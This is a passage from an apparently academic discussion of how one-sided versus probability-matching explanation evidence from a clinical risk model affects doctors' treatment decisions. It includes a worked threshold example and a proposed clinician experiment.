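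| Probability the doctor acts on | Threshold 20% | Threshold 58% | Threshold 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55.0% (full record) | Treat | Don't treat | Don't treat |
| 59.9% (closest matching set) | Treat | Treat | Don't treat |
| 81.8% (most confident set) | Treat | Treat | Treat |

At a threshold of 20%, the one-sided evidence does no harm, because the decision is the same either way. At 70%, it leads to the wrong treatment if the model's 55% is correct. With B = 3 and H = 7, the doctor expects an average net benefit of 0.818 × 3 − 0.182 × 7 = 1.18, but the true average is 0.55 × 3 − 0.45 × 7 = −1.50.

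A wrong impression changes the decision only if the threshold lies between that impression and the correct risk. That range is 26.8 percentage points wide for the one-sided set (55% to 81.8%) and 4.9 points wide for the matching set. These widths are the two sets' fidelity errors, so the fidelity error is the share of all possible thresholds at which a doctor who took the evidence at face value would make a different decision.

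The exact probability matters most when the risk is close to a threshold, when a doctor is comparing treatments with different thresholds, or when several patients need the same intensive-care bed. It also matters when a doctor talks with a family about the chance of survival. In these cases, the screen should show the probability, whatever evidence it shows with it.

Supportive evidence is enough when the user's task is to find something they can judge for themselves, such as when a reviewer checks a suggested billing code against the patient's notes. Once the reviewer has found a clear statement of the diagnosis, it makes no difference whether the model gave the code a probability of 60% or 95%. Passages chosen to reproduce the model's probability would only slow the reviewer down.

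A later note may withdraw an earlier diagnosis, so a reviewer who sees only the supporting passage could approve a diagnosis code that the full record contradicts. Searching for contradictory passages would catch this better than choosing passages that reproduce the model's original probability, because those passages can leave out the contradiction if other omitted text happens to offset its effect.

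### A direct test of the two criteria

An experiment could settle much of the practical dispute by keeping the patients and model the same and varying the evidence clinicians see. Different groups would see the set of evidence that makes the model most confident, the set that most closely matches its full prediction, or the items that contribute most in either direction. Each kind of evidence would appear with and without the model's probability, and another group would see the probability alone. Clinicians would estimate each patient's risk and choose a treatment. The cases would include patients near and far from the treatment threshold, and some for whom the model's prediction is wrong.

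The experiment would be much more sensitive if it asked clinicians for a risk estimate instead of counting correct diagnoses. For the invented patient, the estimates of clinicians who took the evidence at face value would differ by 22 percentage points between the one-sided and matching sets. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, the effect of explanations on accuracy was 2.3 points, and the study would have needed about 2,100 clinicians, instead of 457, for the confidence interval to exclude zero.

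Comparing the groups with and without the printed probability would show whether the number is enough to correct the effect of one-sided evidence. If clinicians who see "55%" give the same estimates whichever findings accompany it, the danger that Jethani and colleagues describe comes mostly from leaving out the number. If the one-sided set still moves their estimates towards 82%, the choice of evidence matters even when the probability is printed.
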